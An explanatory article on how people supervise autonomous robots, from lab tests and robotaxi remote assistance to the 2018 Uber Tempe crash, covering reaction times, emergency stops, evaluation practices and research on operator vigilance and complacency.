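# Human supervision of autonomous robots, from testing to large fleets

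## What does it mean for a person to supervise a robot?

An autonomous robot uses sensor data to choose its own actions, without a person steering it from moment to moment. Robotaxis, pavement delivery robots, drones and humanoids are all autonomous to some degree, and most still work under human supervision. A supervisor is any person responsible for watching, advising, stopping or recovering a robot while it works. The supervisor may sit inside the robot, walk beside it, or work at a desk in another country.

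Suppose a robot is delivering someone's lunch. At a corner, a parked van is blocking the kerb ramp, the short slope from the pavement down to the road. The robot's software finds one way round, which is to go back ten metres to a driveway, follow the gutter past the van, where cars also drive, and rejoin the crossing.

The operator's role can change while the van, the route and the traffic stay the same. If the robot sends this route to an operator and stays where it is until the operator approves, the operator is *in the loop*. If it sets off along the gutter while an operator watches and can halt it, the operator is *on the loop*. If it sets off with nobody watching, and the company looks at the recording next week or never, people are *out of the loop*.

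An approval differs from a veto in what happens when the person does nothing. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, call the person in the loop a "gate" and the person on the loop a "switch". A robot at the kerb waits until the person acting as a gate approves the crossing, but with a switch it crosses unless the person stops it. An operator who approves every request without reading it is still a gate, but provides no useful check. The labels apply to individual decisions, not whole machines. Baum and Laux describe a car that needs human confirmation to change lanes, picks its own route unless someone overrides it, and brakes in an emergency too fast for anyone to correct. One person can be in the loop for the lane change, on the loop for the route, and unable to intervene in time for the braking.

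Not everyone uses these terms the same way. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (2020) reserves "in the loop" for constant physical control, as when a human drives a car. Baum and Laux themselves count a weekly review of logs as slow on-the-loop work, because it can correct what the robot does next, though it cannot change the crossing the robot has already made. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, trace "in the loop" to three fields that give the human different roles. The human prevents harm in aviation, authorises an action in autonomous weapons, and supplies training data in machine learning.

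### Where the idea came from

William Ferrell and Thomas Sheridan set out the idea of supervising a remote machine, rather than steering it, in 1967. They were thinking of space, where a command takes more than a second to reach the Moon and the operator waits as long again to see the result. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) reviewed the remote control of underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms, where murky water, signal delays and clumsy grippers made direct control hard. The alternative was what Ferrell and Sheridan had called supervisory control, in which a computer runs the machine by itself for short periods and under restricted conditions, while a person monitors it from a distance and occasionally reprogrammes it or takes the controls.

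An experimental arm at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology from the late 1970s shows how a person and a robot can divide work. To take a nut off a bolt, the operator recorded a short program that made the arm grip the nut, turn it half a turn and pull. If the pull met more than a set force, the nut was still on the thread and the arm turned it again. Otherwise, the job was finished. The operator watched and could press a stop button or take over with the control stick at any point. The operator now gave instructions and watched instead of guiding each movement, and this arrangement did not require a separate person for each machine.

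### The people and their powers

A *safety operator* sits in or stands beside a robot under test and can take over or stop it at once. For cars, the legal model is the test driver in the *Order to Adopt*, the California Department of Motor Vehicles' (DMV's) rules for autonomous vehicles, who must sit in the driver's seat and be able to take control immediately. The DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* lists what the test driver has to monitor: the surroundings, the response of the steering and brakes, and the behaviour of the driving software.

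A *remote assistant* sends advice or confirmation from a distance, such as "Yes, the street is closed, turn round", while the robot keeps control of its own motion. The British standards vocabulary, BSI (2023), explicitly excludes driving and "any immediate safety critical interventions" from the term. A *remote driver* steers and brakes the vehicle in real time over a data link. A dropped connection matters much more in remote driving than in remote assistance, because it leaves the vehicle without a driver. *Field crew* go to the robot in person to free a wheel, change a tyre or drive it away by hand.

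An *intervention* is any human input that changes what the robot would otherwise have done, such as turning the steering wheel or clicking on a screen, regardless of the person's role.

A robot's *operating domain* is the set of places, speeds, weather and tasks it is approved for. For the lunch robot, it might be dry pavements in one district, by day. Engineers and regulators call this the "operational design domain". A *safe stop* is the stable state a robot enters when it cannot continue because it has left its domain or something has broken. For vehicles, the technical name is "minimal risk condition", which the California DMV defines as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash.

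Stopping a robot is not always harmless. *Updating our understanding of situation awareness in relation to remote operators* (Mutzenich, Durant and colleagues, 2021) reports disagreement within the industry over whether a car should halt if that leaves it standing in a line of traffic. Stopping safely is harder for some other robots. A drone has to land somewhere, and a two-legged humanoid falls over if it simply cuts its power.

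A dependable safe stop allows the supervisor to be far away or busy. The trucking company Aurora (2026) told a US senator that a truck's safety should not suffer if, for whatever reason, no remote specialist answers its request. The truck would, for example, pull off the freeway by itself. This is a design requirement, not a record of how often the trucks meet it, but it makes the vehicle responsible for staying safe, and remote assistance depends on this.

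The number of robots per person on duty is the *supervision ratio*. Waymo, the largest American robotaxi operator, has about 70 remote agents on duty at any time for some 3,000 vehicles, or roughly 43 vehicles per agent, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). Waymo states in *Advice not control* that its remote staff only answer requests from the cars and do not continuously monitor any vehicle.

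### Autonomy and supervision are separate scales

How much supervision a robot needs depends on the harm it could do as well as on its ability. Some robots are supervised only until they are good enough to work alone. But a cheap robot vacuum cleaner that blunders around a flat by bumping into the furniture can work all day in an empty home, because the worst it is likely to do is break a vase. A robotaxi under test has a paid adult at the wheel throughout, even though it can handle city traffic for hours, because a mistake could kill someone.

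In *Robotic Supervised Autonomy*, Li (2019) says that the intensity of supervision increases with the danger of the operation. He gives surgery as an example of work where the rules are hard to state and even experts can disagree about the result, so human judgement remains part of the process however skilled the machine becomes.

The word "autonomy" causes part of the confusion. In *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards*, Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues (2024) find two kinds of definition. One treats autonomy as the ability to act in and adapt to a complex environment, and the other treats it as the absence of human oversight. Under the second definition, a robot would become more autonomous whenever its supervisor stopped watching, even if its abilities stayed the same. Gipiškis and colleagues therefore grade capability and supervision separately. California's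 rules make the same distinction, since a test vehicle is still legally autonomous when a person monitors it from inside.

Companies with similar delivery robots on similar pavements have planned for different amounts of human help. According to the trade magazine R&D World, Coco relied on human assistance to reach many cities early, Starship aimed for more than 99% autonomy with remote help as a fallback, and Serve aimed for robots that handle most situations alone within set zones. But *Coco's new delivery robot is hitting the streets, literally* (Jones, 2026) reports that in February 2026 Coco launched a model that works without remote human drivers.

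Supervision depends on communication as well as danger and cost. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) matches in-the-loop control to decisions with long gaps between them, such as planning a trajectory, and suggests leaving people out of the loop where regular contact with an operator is impossible. A spacecraft behind a planet is temporarily unsupervised because it is out of contact, regardless of how capable it is.

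### Four steps against the clock

To be useful, a supervisor has to notice that something is wrong, understand it, decide what to do, and act before the harm happens.

A safety operator can notice a problem through the windscreen, but a remote assistant who answers requests depends on the robot to call for help, which it can do only for problems its software detects. In AutoVision News' *AVSC Best Practice Defines Differences Between Remote Assistance & Remote Driving*, the safety researcher Philip Koopman said that frequent calls for help might be a concern for cost but not for safety. He was worried about a vehicle that "is driving confused without realizing it" and so doesn't call when it should.

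People take longer to understand a scene than to notice what is in it. Mutzenich and colleagues use a standard account from the psychologist Mica Endsley, in which a person perceives the objects in a scene, comprehends what they mean, and projects what will happen next. A driver might edge slowly through a crowd standing in the road, but not if the people have gathered round someone lying injured. A remote supervisor has to tell the difference through cameras that give weaker cues to depth, with poor sound or none, and without having seen what happened in the minute before.

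A person who sees the world through a robot's sensors can also miss what the sensors miss. In March 2026 a Coco robot crashed into a glass bus shelter after its remote operator chose to steer around a post by going through the shelter. In GRASP Lab's *Delivery robots still learning from ‘edge cases,’ scientists say*, a company vice president said that dim light had made the glass hard for the robot's sensors to detect, and he blamed both the conditions and the operator's judgement.

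A supervisor may have very little time to decide and act. Suppose a car is travelling at 15 metres per second (54 km/h) towards an obstacle 30 metres ahead that its software has failed to recognise. The car will reach the obstacle in 30 ÷ 15 = 2 seconds, but the supervisor has less time than that because the car needs room to stop. Hard braking on a dry road slows the car by about 7.5 metres per second every second. The stopping distance is the speed squared divided by twice the deceleration, or 225 ÷ 15 = 15 metres. The brakes must therefore come on within the first 15 metres, which the car covers in one second.

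A person in the driver's seat might just manage to stop in time. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025), a review of experiments on drivers who take over from automation, reports an average takeover time of 2.72 seconds, with study means from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The review also cites 1,143 takeovers reported by four vehicle manufacturers, whose means ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds. An alert driver at the quickest company would barely stop in time, and most others would hit the obstacle. Experimenters usually allow far more time. In a driving simulator at Delft University of Technology, described in *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025), the takeover request came 7 seconds before the collision. At 15 metres per second, that would be 105 metres of warning.

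An equally quick person at a remote desk would brake too late, even if they were already watching this car with a hand on a working brake. Waymo gives a median delay of about 150 milliseconds each way for its American centres, so sending the picture out and the command back takes about 0.3 seconds of the one second available. Adding the 0.83 seconds of the quickest group means the brakes come on 0.13 seconds late, and the car strikes the obstacle at about 5.4 metres per second, or 19 km/h. The impact is harder with staff abroad, where Waymo's median is 250 milliseconds each way. Delay also makes the driving itself worse. *Safety, Efficiency, and Mental Workload of Predictive Display in Simulated Teledriving* (2025) reports that a remote driver's sense of the vehicle's position and heading drifts from the actual ones, and that the risk persists at delays of 150 to 250 milliseconds.

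The realistic case is much worse because the remote person is usually doing something else when the alert arrives. Mutzenich and colleagues cite field trials of semi-autonomous vehicles in varied terrain, where remote operators took about 29 seconds to understand the situation when the vehicle reported what had gone wrong and 162 seconds when it could not. At 15 metres per second, a car travels 435 metres in the shorter time and about 2.4 kilometres in the longer. Those vehicles were not modern robotaxis, and better displays have probably reduced the delay. But even if an interface cut the shorter time to a tenth, the operator would still need 2.9 seconds to understand the situation, and the car would hit the obstacle after two.

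The remote supervisor becomes valuable again if the same car has instead stopped at a road closure. If it is clear of traffic, nothing bad happens in the next 29 seconds, or the next 162. The supervisor can look through the cameras, work out that the cones block the whole street and not just one lane, and suggest another way. A slow response only makes the passenger impatient and perhaps holds up the cars behind.

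The faster a robot travels, the less time an operator has to step in. At a walking pace of 1.5 metres per second, the lunch robot would take 20 seconds to cover those 30 metres, which is long enough for an operator who is already watching to intervene. Jones reports that Coco's new model can travel at up to 13 miles per hour on streets and bike lanes. At that speed, it would cover the same distance in about five seconds.

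Remote staff can resolve a robot's hesitation, because a robot that stops and asks for help gives them the time they need, though they can still reach a wrong answer, as the bus shelter shows. They cannot catch an error that a robot makes confidently and at speed, because they have no time to intervene, and hiring more of them would not help. The robot itself or a person on the spot has to prevent that kind of error.

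People can still influence the fast errors beforehand. Baum and Laux give the example of someone who adjusts how sensitive the emergency braking is, or at what distance it triggers. A company can also lower the speed limit or shrink the operating domain. During testing, when nobody yet knows whether those settings are right, the safety operator is there to step in if they are wrong. This works only while the operator is paying attention, and Mitchell and colleagues stress that having an overseer does not guarantee reliable oversight.

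## What do human supervisors do while a robot is being tested?

Supervisors prepare for each test run, watch the robot during it, and follow up afterwards. Suppose a team is testing a wheeled, one-armed robot that clears cups from the tables in an office kitchen. Before the robot moves, someone approves the task and the room, briefs the operators, and limits the robot's speed and force. During the run, an operator watches and, if necessary, stops the robot or takes over. Afterwards, someone puts the cups back, records how the robot did, and decides whether the next run may go ahead. Different people may do these jobs, but in a small laboratory one graduate student may do them all.

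### Before the first run

The team starts by removing hazards. In a kitchen, they put the knives and the kettle in a cupboard, and an engineer enters a boundary that the robot must not cross. The team then sets a speed limit based on how quickly the operator can react. Factories conventionally limit a robot arm to 250 millimetres per second while someone is working with it inside its fence. At that speed, the arm travels another 25 centimetres if the operator takes a second to press the stop button. At a metre per second, it would travel another metre, which is far enough in a small kitchen to hit someone at the next table.

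A force limit halts the robot when the measured load on its joints passes a threshold, without relying on a person to react. Strong resistance while the arm is lifting an empty cup, for example, probably means it has hit a table or a person. The threshold has to be high enough that the robot can lift a full mug, but low enough that it stops before the arm presses hard against someone.

The operators also need to know what has changed since they last worked with the robot. Someone who has learned that it always slows down near chairs will expect the wrong thing if an update has removed that behavior. For road tests, AVSC (2019), a guide from the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, an industry group, recommends a briefing at least once a day on new software, known limitations, the route, the weather and what to do after a crash. The preparations start again whenever the crew, vehicle or trip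 changes.

### Ways to stop a robot

The emergency stop is usually a large red button on or near the machine. Safety standards for machinery distinguish three kinds of stop. Category 0 cuts power to the motors immediately. Category 1 uses the motors to stop the machine, then cuts power. Category 2 stops the machine but leaves the power on, so it does not qualify as an emergency stop.

Unlike the red button, which does nothing until someone presses it, an *enabling switch* lets the robot move only while the operator holds the switch in its middle position. The robot stops if the operator lets go or squeezes hard, since a frightened person might do either, and it also stops if the operator faints. But each robot needs its own operator with one hand on the switch, so nobody can supervise a fleet this way.

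A fence protects people even when nobody is paying attention, because it keeps them out of the robot's reach and opening its gate trips a switch that stops the machine. *How Industrial Robot Safety Was Written In Blood* (Posch, 2026) begins with a death at a Ford factory in Michigan on 25 January 1979. After a problem with the automated inventory system, a worker named Robert Williams climbed in among the storage shelves, and the robot that fetched parts there struck and killed him.

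An exclusion zone also keeps people away from the robot, but without a fence. A laser scanner might stop the robot when someone steps over a line on the floor. If the line is only tape, the zone depends on people not crossing it.

### Why switching off a humanoid is dangerous

When an operator cuts the power to the kitchen robot, its wheels stop and brakes lock the joints of its arm. A humanoid falls when it loses power, because it stays upright only while its motors keep correcting its balance.

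A falling humanoid can be treated roughly as a stiff pole tipping over around its foot. The top of a pole of length L reaches the floor at a speed of √(3gL), where g is the acceleration due to gravity. For a pole 1.7 metres tall, that is √(3 × 9.8 × 1.7), or about 7 metres per second (25 km/h). A real humanoid would probably buckle at the knees and land more slowly, but tens of kilograms of machinery would still fall in a direction the operator can't control. If the operator presses the button because the robot is walking towards a child, the robot might fall on the child.

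A gentler stop cuts the power only after the robot has crouched or sat down, which makes it a category 1 stop. But crouching requires working sensors, software and joints, and the operator may be pressing the button because one of these has failed. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that researchers are working on control methods that cope with faults and falls, while safety standards lag behind the technology.

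In early tests, the team can avoid the problem by attaching the robot to a gantry, an overhead frame with a strap that runs down to the robot's torso. The strap has to be slack enough not to hold the robot up and hide its mistakes while it walks, but short enough to catch the robot before it hits the floor. While the strap is attached, the operator can cut the power at any time.

No international safety standard has been written for balancing robots in factories. In the proposal for one, ISO 25785-1, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) noted that its standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes these robots and that its standards for industrial robots do not address the risks of moving around. Work started in July 2025 and is planned to take three years, according to *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* by Novanta, a supplier that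 takes part in the working group.

In June 2026, ISO's website listed *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots* as a committee draft under review. The standard still needed a wider vote and final approval, and should be published in about mid-2028 if the work stays on schedule. It applies only to industrial settings, so it does not cover a humanoid that clears cups in someone's home.

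### Watching several robots at once

A person watching one robot can keep a hand near the stop button, but some supervisors watch several robots at once. *AutoRT* (Ahn, Dwibedi and colleagues, 2024) describes a Google DeepMind project in which one person supervised three to five mobile robots, or up to eight that stayed in one place. Over seven months, 53 robots made about 77,000 attempts at tasks in four office buildings, with more than 20 running at once at the peak.

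The aim was to collect varied training data, so the robots chose their own tasks. Each robot drove to a spot with objects nearby and took a picture. One AI model described the scene, and a language model suggested tasks. A second request to a language model then either rejected each task or assigned it to a scripted grasping routine, a learned controller called RT-2, or a person who would control the arm directly.

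Both steps used a written list of rules, which the researchers called a robot constitution. It opened with a version of Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics. In this version, a robot may not injure a human, must protect itself unless that would injure a human, and must obey orders unless that would break either of the other laws. Asimov ranked obedience above self-protection, but Ahn and colleagues swapped the two because, at the time, their robots needed protection from people's requests more than people needed protection from the robots.

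The other, more practical rules barred tasks involving people, animals or other living things, and any contact with sharp or electrical objects. They also barred the robots from lifting anything heavier than a book or attempting a job that needed two arms. The user could add an instruction as a last rule, such as to collect gardening tasks.

In a sample of 259 tasks from 64 scenes, the filter missed 14 of the 31 tasks that the researchers judged unsafe or impossible. It also rejected 28 acceptable tasks, but Ahn and colleagues consider this better than letting bad ones through. All 14 misses occurred when the system was looking for tasks for a person to perform, where the prompt called for variety. The people controlling the arms refused to do them. They could refuse because these tasks could not start without them, whereas the scripted routine and RT-2 did not need anyone's agreement.

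The researchers also set up scenes with lifelike toy animals, sharp objects and people. Without the rules or the filter, 9 of 50 suggested tasks were safe. With the rules at both steps, 25 of the 30 tasks that got through were safe, so one in six was still unsafe.

People controlled the robot arm for the more difficult tasks. In the researchers' examples for the filter, the scripted routine picks up a tea bag, while a person handles counting the sweets in a drawer and putting beans into a coffee grinder. People succeeded in 82% of 3,060 attempts, the scripted routine in 21% of 73,293, and RT-2 in 4.7% of 936. People also reset some scenes by hand, removed objects that the robots could not handle safely, and put out different toys and drinks cans each day to vary the tasks.

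Meanwhile, at least one person had to keep every robot in sight unless barriers surrounded the work area. The robots paused automatically if the force on a joint passed a limit, and each had a physical emergency stop. With three robots per person, the system chose human control for less than a third of attempts, so on average no more than one robot at a time needed it. But a supervisor steering one arm can only glance at the other two. That is easier to accept when the usual failure is an arm missing a sponge than when the robot is a two-tonne vehicle on a shared road.

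### Resetting the scene and scoring the run

*RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025) compared seven general-purpose robot controllers, known as policies, on the same type of arm at seven universities. An evaluator arranged some objects, wrote an instruction, and ran two policies one after the other without knowing which was which. Between runs, the evaluator put everything back as closely as possible to where it had been. If one policy had to pick up a cup in the middle of the table and the other a cup at the edge, the cup's position might explain the difference in their results. The evaluators made 612 of these comparisons and also tried the other five policies on each task, for a total of 612 × 7 = 4,284 runs.

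The evaluator scored each run from 0 (no progress) to 100 (complete success), chose the better of the two policies, and explained the choice in writing. Evaluators regularly gave both policies the same score but still preferred one, for example because it moved faster or more confidently, which a success rate alone would not have shown.

A specially trained evaluator first ran each new policy in a few scenes, ready to step in quickly if it was about to damage the robot. Atreya and colleagues compare this person to the test driver of an autonomous car. Only policies that passed this check went out to the other evaluators.

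People can disagree about how well a run went. On the test platform in *RoboDojo* (2026), three people score a recording of each run without knowing which policy was in control, and the final score is the average of the three. Each policy gets ten runs per task, and the system replays a saved layout before each run so that every policy starts from the same arrangement. Developers can appeal a score they think is wrong.

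*X2Real* (2026) concludes that large real-world evaluations are slow and costly because each trial often involves manual work, such as arranging the scene, monitoring safety and judging success. *ScaleEvals* (2026) avoids much of the resetting by using acrylic barriers to keep five to seven objects within the robot's reach, so the robot can continue without a person fetching what it drops. Every policy starts with the same arrangement and gets the same amount of time, but the scenes diverge as the objects move, so the comparison needs enough attempts for lucky and unlucky positions to average out.

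### Training drivers and crews for road tests

Testers can't fence off a car on a public road, so more of the protection has to come from the crew. The main guidance is *J3018* (2020), which the engineering society SAE International revised to include the AVSC guide. It covers test drivers inside the vehicle but not remote driving.

AVSC wants recruits with at least three years' driving experience and no serious traffic offences in the past three years. They should like new technology but expect it to fail. Training starts with ordinary driving on a closed course, including evasive manoeuvres. Classes then cover the car's sensors and software, so trainees know what the car is likely to miss.

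The takeover drills also happen on the closed course. At first, actors perform scripted scenes in front of the car and it responds as the trainers expect, so the trainee learns what normal behaviour looks like. The trainers then introduce situations that the car cannot handle, or run it with part of the system degraded, and the trainee has to notice and take control. AVSC says never to do this on public roads. Trainees who pass a written test and a driving assessment go out on the road under supervision. Qualified drivers repeat the drills periodically because they get less practice with real faults as the car improves.

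Early tests call for a crew of two, one to watch the road and one to monitor the system. SAE also recommends pairs so that the two can keep each other attentive, according to Gardner Web's *SAE Updates Standards for AV Test Drivers*. In the trucks described in Aurora's *Driverless Safety Report 2025* (2025), the pilot has a commercial licence and can take over by turning the wheel or pressing a pedal. The co-pilot watches a laptop display of what the software has detected, which can reveal an error before the truck acts on it. For example, if a cyclist is visible through the windscreen but missing from the display, the co-pilot can warn the pilot.

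Aurora runs some trips without a co-pilot once a software version is close to release and performs well enough. The pilot is then alone, as the operator was in the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018.

For road tests, AVSC suggests a 15-minute break for every two hours of autonomous driving, adjusted for how demanding the route is and how mature the system is. It bans personal phones and food, and recommends a monitoring system that checks whether the driver is looking at the road.

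### What a takeover hides

When an operator takes over to avoid a possible crash, no one can find out whether the car would have crashed otherwise. If the operator brakes for a pedestrian, the car might have been about to brake by itself half a second later, or it might not have detected the pedestrian at all.

Operators often take over when they do not need to, because they are trained to do so whenever they feel uncomfortable, as the engineer Brad Templeton explains in Brad Ideas' *What do California disengagement reports tell us?* He lists several possible reasons for a takeover. The operator may have been overcautious, another driver may have been at fault, or the car may have been stuck without endangering anyone. The car may also have been about to do something wrong, which could be harmless or dangerous. A bare count of takeovers does not separate these cases. Companies with California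 testing permits drove more than 9 million miles in the year to November 2025, according to the California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test Miles* (2026), so there are many takeovers to sort.

Developers sort takeovers by replaying them in simulation. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) describes Waymo's method. Engineers give the driving software the car's position, speed and sensor recordings from just before the takeover, and let it continue for a few seconds as if nobody had touched the controls. They use the same version of the software that was in the car. Then they check whether the simulated car would have collided with anything else on the road.

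Vehicles can overlap in the replay even when they would not have crashed on the road. Suppose the car starts to slow for someone standing near a crossing. The operator sees that the person is not going to cross, takes over and maintains speed, so the driver behind has no reason to brake. In the replay, the test car slows and the recorded car behind drives through it. A real driver would have reacted, so the engineers replace the recording with a model of how a person brakes or swerves after a realistic delay. If the two vehicles still touch, the engineers use the speed and angle of the impact to estimate how likely an injury is.

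Schwall and colleagues report that more than 99.9% of disengagements would have led to no contact, but they count every time the autonomous mode was turned off, and only a tiny fraction of those were for safety reasons. The number of collisions is more informative. In 6.1 million miles with operators and 65,000 without, Waymo's cars had 18 actual contacts, and simulated replays added 29 more. Of the eight most severe events, in which an airbag did or would have deployed, five happened only in simulation.

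The simulated crashes also differed in kind from the real ones. Of the rear-end collisions, 14 were real and 2 simulated. Of the angled collisions, such as when one car turns across another's path, 1 was real and 14 simulated. An operator can brake for a car that turns across the road ahead but can do little about one that comes from behind. The real crashes were therefore mostly ones that operators could not prevent, and using them to predict how the cars would do without an operator would badly underestimate angled collisions.

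Waymo's replays model only one response for each simulated driver, although a slightly slower person might have turned a near miss into a crash. Schwall and colleagues describe the results as informative but not definitive. Replaying a robot arm's movements may be harder, because whether a cup slips depends on details that a camera does not record, such as friction. Atreya and colleagues note that even realistic simulators sometimes inaccurately predict how a policy will perform on a real robot.

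At the end of the shift, the crew reports what happened. AVSC recommends documenting every unplanned intervention. A separate team reviews any new kind of event, and known problems go into the next crew's briefing. Aurora replays interventions to judge its current software and to test later versions.

The kitchen team can decide informally whether to run the robot again tomorrow. In larger companies, a committee makes the bigger decisions. Aurora's safety review board looks at test results and unresolved risks before a driverless launch, and can ask for more work before it signs off. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) compares the collision rate estimated from driving and replays with that of human drivers, but treats neither driving nor simulation as enough on its own.

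At the robotaxi company Motional, a similar board decides whether to approve each software release, hardware change and deployment, according to the company's *Voluntary Safety Self-Assessment* (2026). Employees who see a danger can use a "red button" process to call for an immediate safety stop.

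## Why do test operators miss failures they are there to catch?

Safety operators spend hours watching a machine that nearly always does the right thing, and people are bad at staying attentive to such a task. The March 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, is an unusually well-documented example of a lapse in attention, because the car logged what its software detected while a camera filmed the operator. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, presented the evidence in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

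### The last six seconds

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March, a Volvo XC90 running Uber's experimental driving software was on its second lap of an 11.2-mile test route. The software had been driving for 19 minutes, and the car was doing about 44 miles per hour. Elaine Herzberg, 49, was pushing a bicycle across the road where there was no crossing. The operator, Rafaela Vasquez, was alone in the car.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Software | Operator's gaze |
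|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44 | Radar detects Herzberg; label: vehicle | Down, since about 6 seconds before impact |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | 45 | Label switches between "other" and "vehicle"; predicted path: standing still or moving along the next lane | Down |
| 2.6 | 45 | Label: bicycle; predicted path still clear of the car | Down |
| 1.5 | 44 | Label: other, partly in the car's lane; plans to steer around | Down |
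| 1.2 | 43 | Label: bicycle, directly ahead; too late to steer around; holds off braking for one second | Down, then up at about 1 second |
| 0.2 | 40 | Sounds an alert and plans a gentle slowdown | On the road |
| 0.02 | 39 | Switches off as the operator turns the wheel | On the road |

Vasquez braked 0.7 seconds after the impact. Herzberg died at the scene.

The sensors picked Herzberg up early enough, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian. It predicted where an object would go from its type and its recent positions, and it discarded those positions whenever the type changed. Each time it reclassified her, it lost the record that she had been walking steadily towards the car's lane. Uber had also not designed the software to account for people crossing the road away from a crossing.

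Uber deliberately delayed braking because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. If avoiding a collision needed a deceleration of more than 7 metres per second squared, the software waited one second while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. The operator got no alert when this second began. If the crash was unavoidable when the second ended, the software slowed the car gently, because Uber had not programmed it to brake hard just to soften an impact. Braking at the permitted maximum from 1.2 seconds before impact would have cut the impact speed from 39 to roughly 18 miles per hour, if the brakes had reached full force at once.

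The Volvo came with automatic emergency braking, but Uber disabled it whenever the experimental software was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes could not prioritize between commands from the two systems. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's walk, assuming ideal sensors. With the factory braking on and no action by the driver, the car missed her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 miles per hour in the other three.

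Vasquez, the operator, had a television show streaming on her phone throughout the trip. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put the phone. She looked down 23 times in the last three minutes. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash, but the tablet recorded no input.

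The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. The car came out of a bend 3.9 seconds before impact, with Herzberg in view under the streetlights, and full braking within the next 1.9 seconds would have stopped it in time. Braking later would still have slowed the car somewhat. The operator had little time to react, but Uber told its operators to keep their hands just above the wheel and a foot above the brake so that they could take over quickly.

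### From two operators to one

Until the autumn of 2017, each Uber test car carried two people. One sat behind the wheel and watched the road, and the other noted unusual events on a laptop. Uber then installed a tablet that made the notes quicker to enter, and gave both jobs to the driver. The company told investigators that the change let it put more cars on the road. Fortune (2019) reported that other companies, such as General Motors' Cruise, used two operators.

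Removing the second operator added to the driver's work, since the driver now had to look away from the road to enter a note. It also left no one else in the car to watch the road or notice the driver using a phone. Uber relied partly on operators to report each other's infractions, which was hard to do when they worked in separate cars.

Uber already had cameras pointing at its operators, but managers seldom watched the footage, and usually only after someone had reported a problem. Even so, between April 2017 and February 2018 they caught 18 operators breaking the ban on phones. Uber retrained nine and dismissed nine. Nobody had reported Vasquez, and she had received a performance award for the last quarter of 2017.

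### Cause and punishment

The NTSB voted 3–0 that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the software because she was distracted by her phone. It listed Uber's weak risk assessment, poor oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors. It also listed Herzberg's decision to cross there, possibly under the influence of drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. NTSB chairman Robert Sumwalt called the collision "the last link of a long chain" of decisions by an organisation that had not put safety first, according to Insurance Journal (2019).

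In *Death By Uber 4*, the human-factors specialist Marc Green argues that dozens of uneventful laps made a loss of vigilance inevitable, and that it therefore makes little sense to name the operator as the cause and the company as a contributor. He also dislikes the term "automation complacency" because it implies that the fault lies in the operator's mind.

What happened in Tempe was not inevitable, because Vasquez could have left her phone in her bag instead of putting it in the console before the car left the garage. But Uber had already caught 18 operators with phones, even though it rarely checked, so it had reason to expect another. Even if Vasquez was at fault for watching television, Uber may still have built a test programme that depended on no operator doing so.

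Arizona prosecutors said in March 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable. But in September 2020 they charged Vasquez with negligent homicide, according to Arizona State Law Journal's *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, The Independent reported.

Uber settled with Herzberg's family. It stopped all road testing the day after the crash, closed its Tempe operation that May, and resumed testing in December 2018 on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 miles per hour. The cars again had two operators, and the Volvo's own emergency braking stayed on. Engineers removed the one-second delay and made the software keep an object's past positions when its label changed. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new software started braking more than four seconds before the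 original moment of impact.

### How attention fades during a watch

In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth wanted to know how long airborne radar operators could work before they started to miss things. He had people watch a pointer that moved round a blank dial one step per second, as Shalev describes in *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*. They had to report each time the pointer skipped a step, which it did twelve times in 20 minutes. Some people watched for an hour, some for two hours, and some for two half-hours with a half-hour break between them.

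People missed more skips after the first 30 minutes and did not recover while the watch continued. Those who took the break then detected skips as well as they had at the start. A telephone message an hour in, urging the watcher to try harder, also sharply improved detection. Telling people to expect more skips while an aircraft on a second display was in a danger zone made no difference. Shalev calls the decline drastic, but the US National Academies put it at about 10% after half an hour, with a slower fall over the rest of the two hours.

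Mackworth's watchers had a skip to find every 100 seconds on average, whereas a safety operator may go days without a dangerous error to catch, so his dial experiment probably understates how much an operator's attention fades. But fading attention cannot be the main explanation for the Tempe crash, because Vasquez's longest look down, which lasted 26.5 seconds, came only about a quarter of an hour after she reached the public road. It happened on the same stretch where the car hit Herzberg one lap later.

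### How reliable machines lose their audience

Complacency fits the Tempe crash better. A 2010 review by the psychologists Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, which the NTSB drew on, describes complacency as paying too little attention to an automated system, usually because the system rarely fails. A person can be complacent while wide awake and busy with something else.

Parasuraman had tested this with Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh in an experiment published in 1993. In four half-hour sessions on a flight simulator, volunteers steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automated system monitored the engine gauges. The system sometimes missed a fault, which the volunteers were supposed to catch. Its reliability was constant for one group and went up and down for the other. After about 20 minutes, the group with constant reliability was substantially worse at catching the faults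 the system missed. When volunteers had only the gauges to watch, they caught these faults very well with either version of the system.

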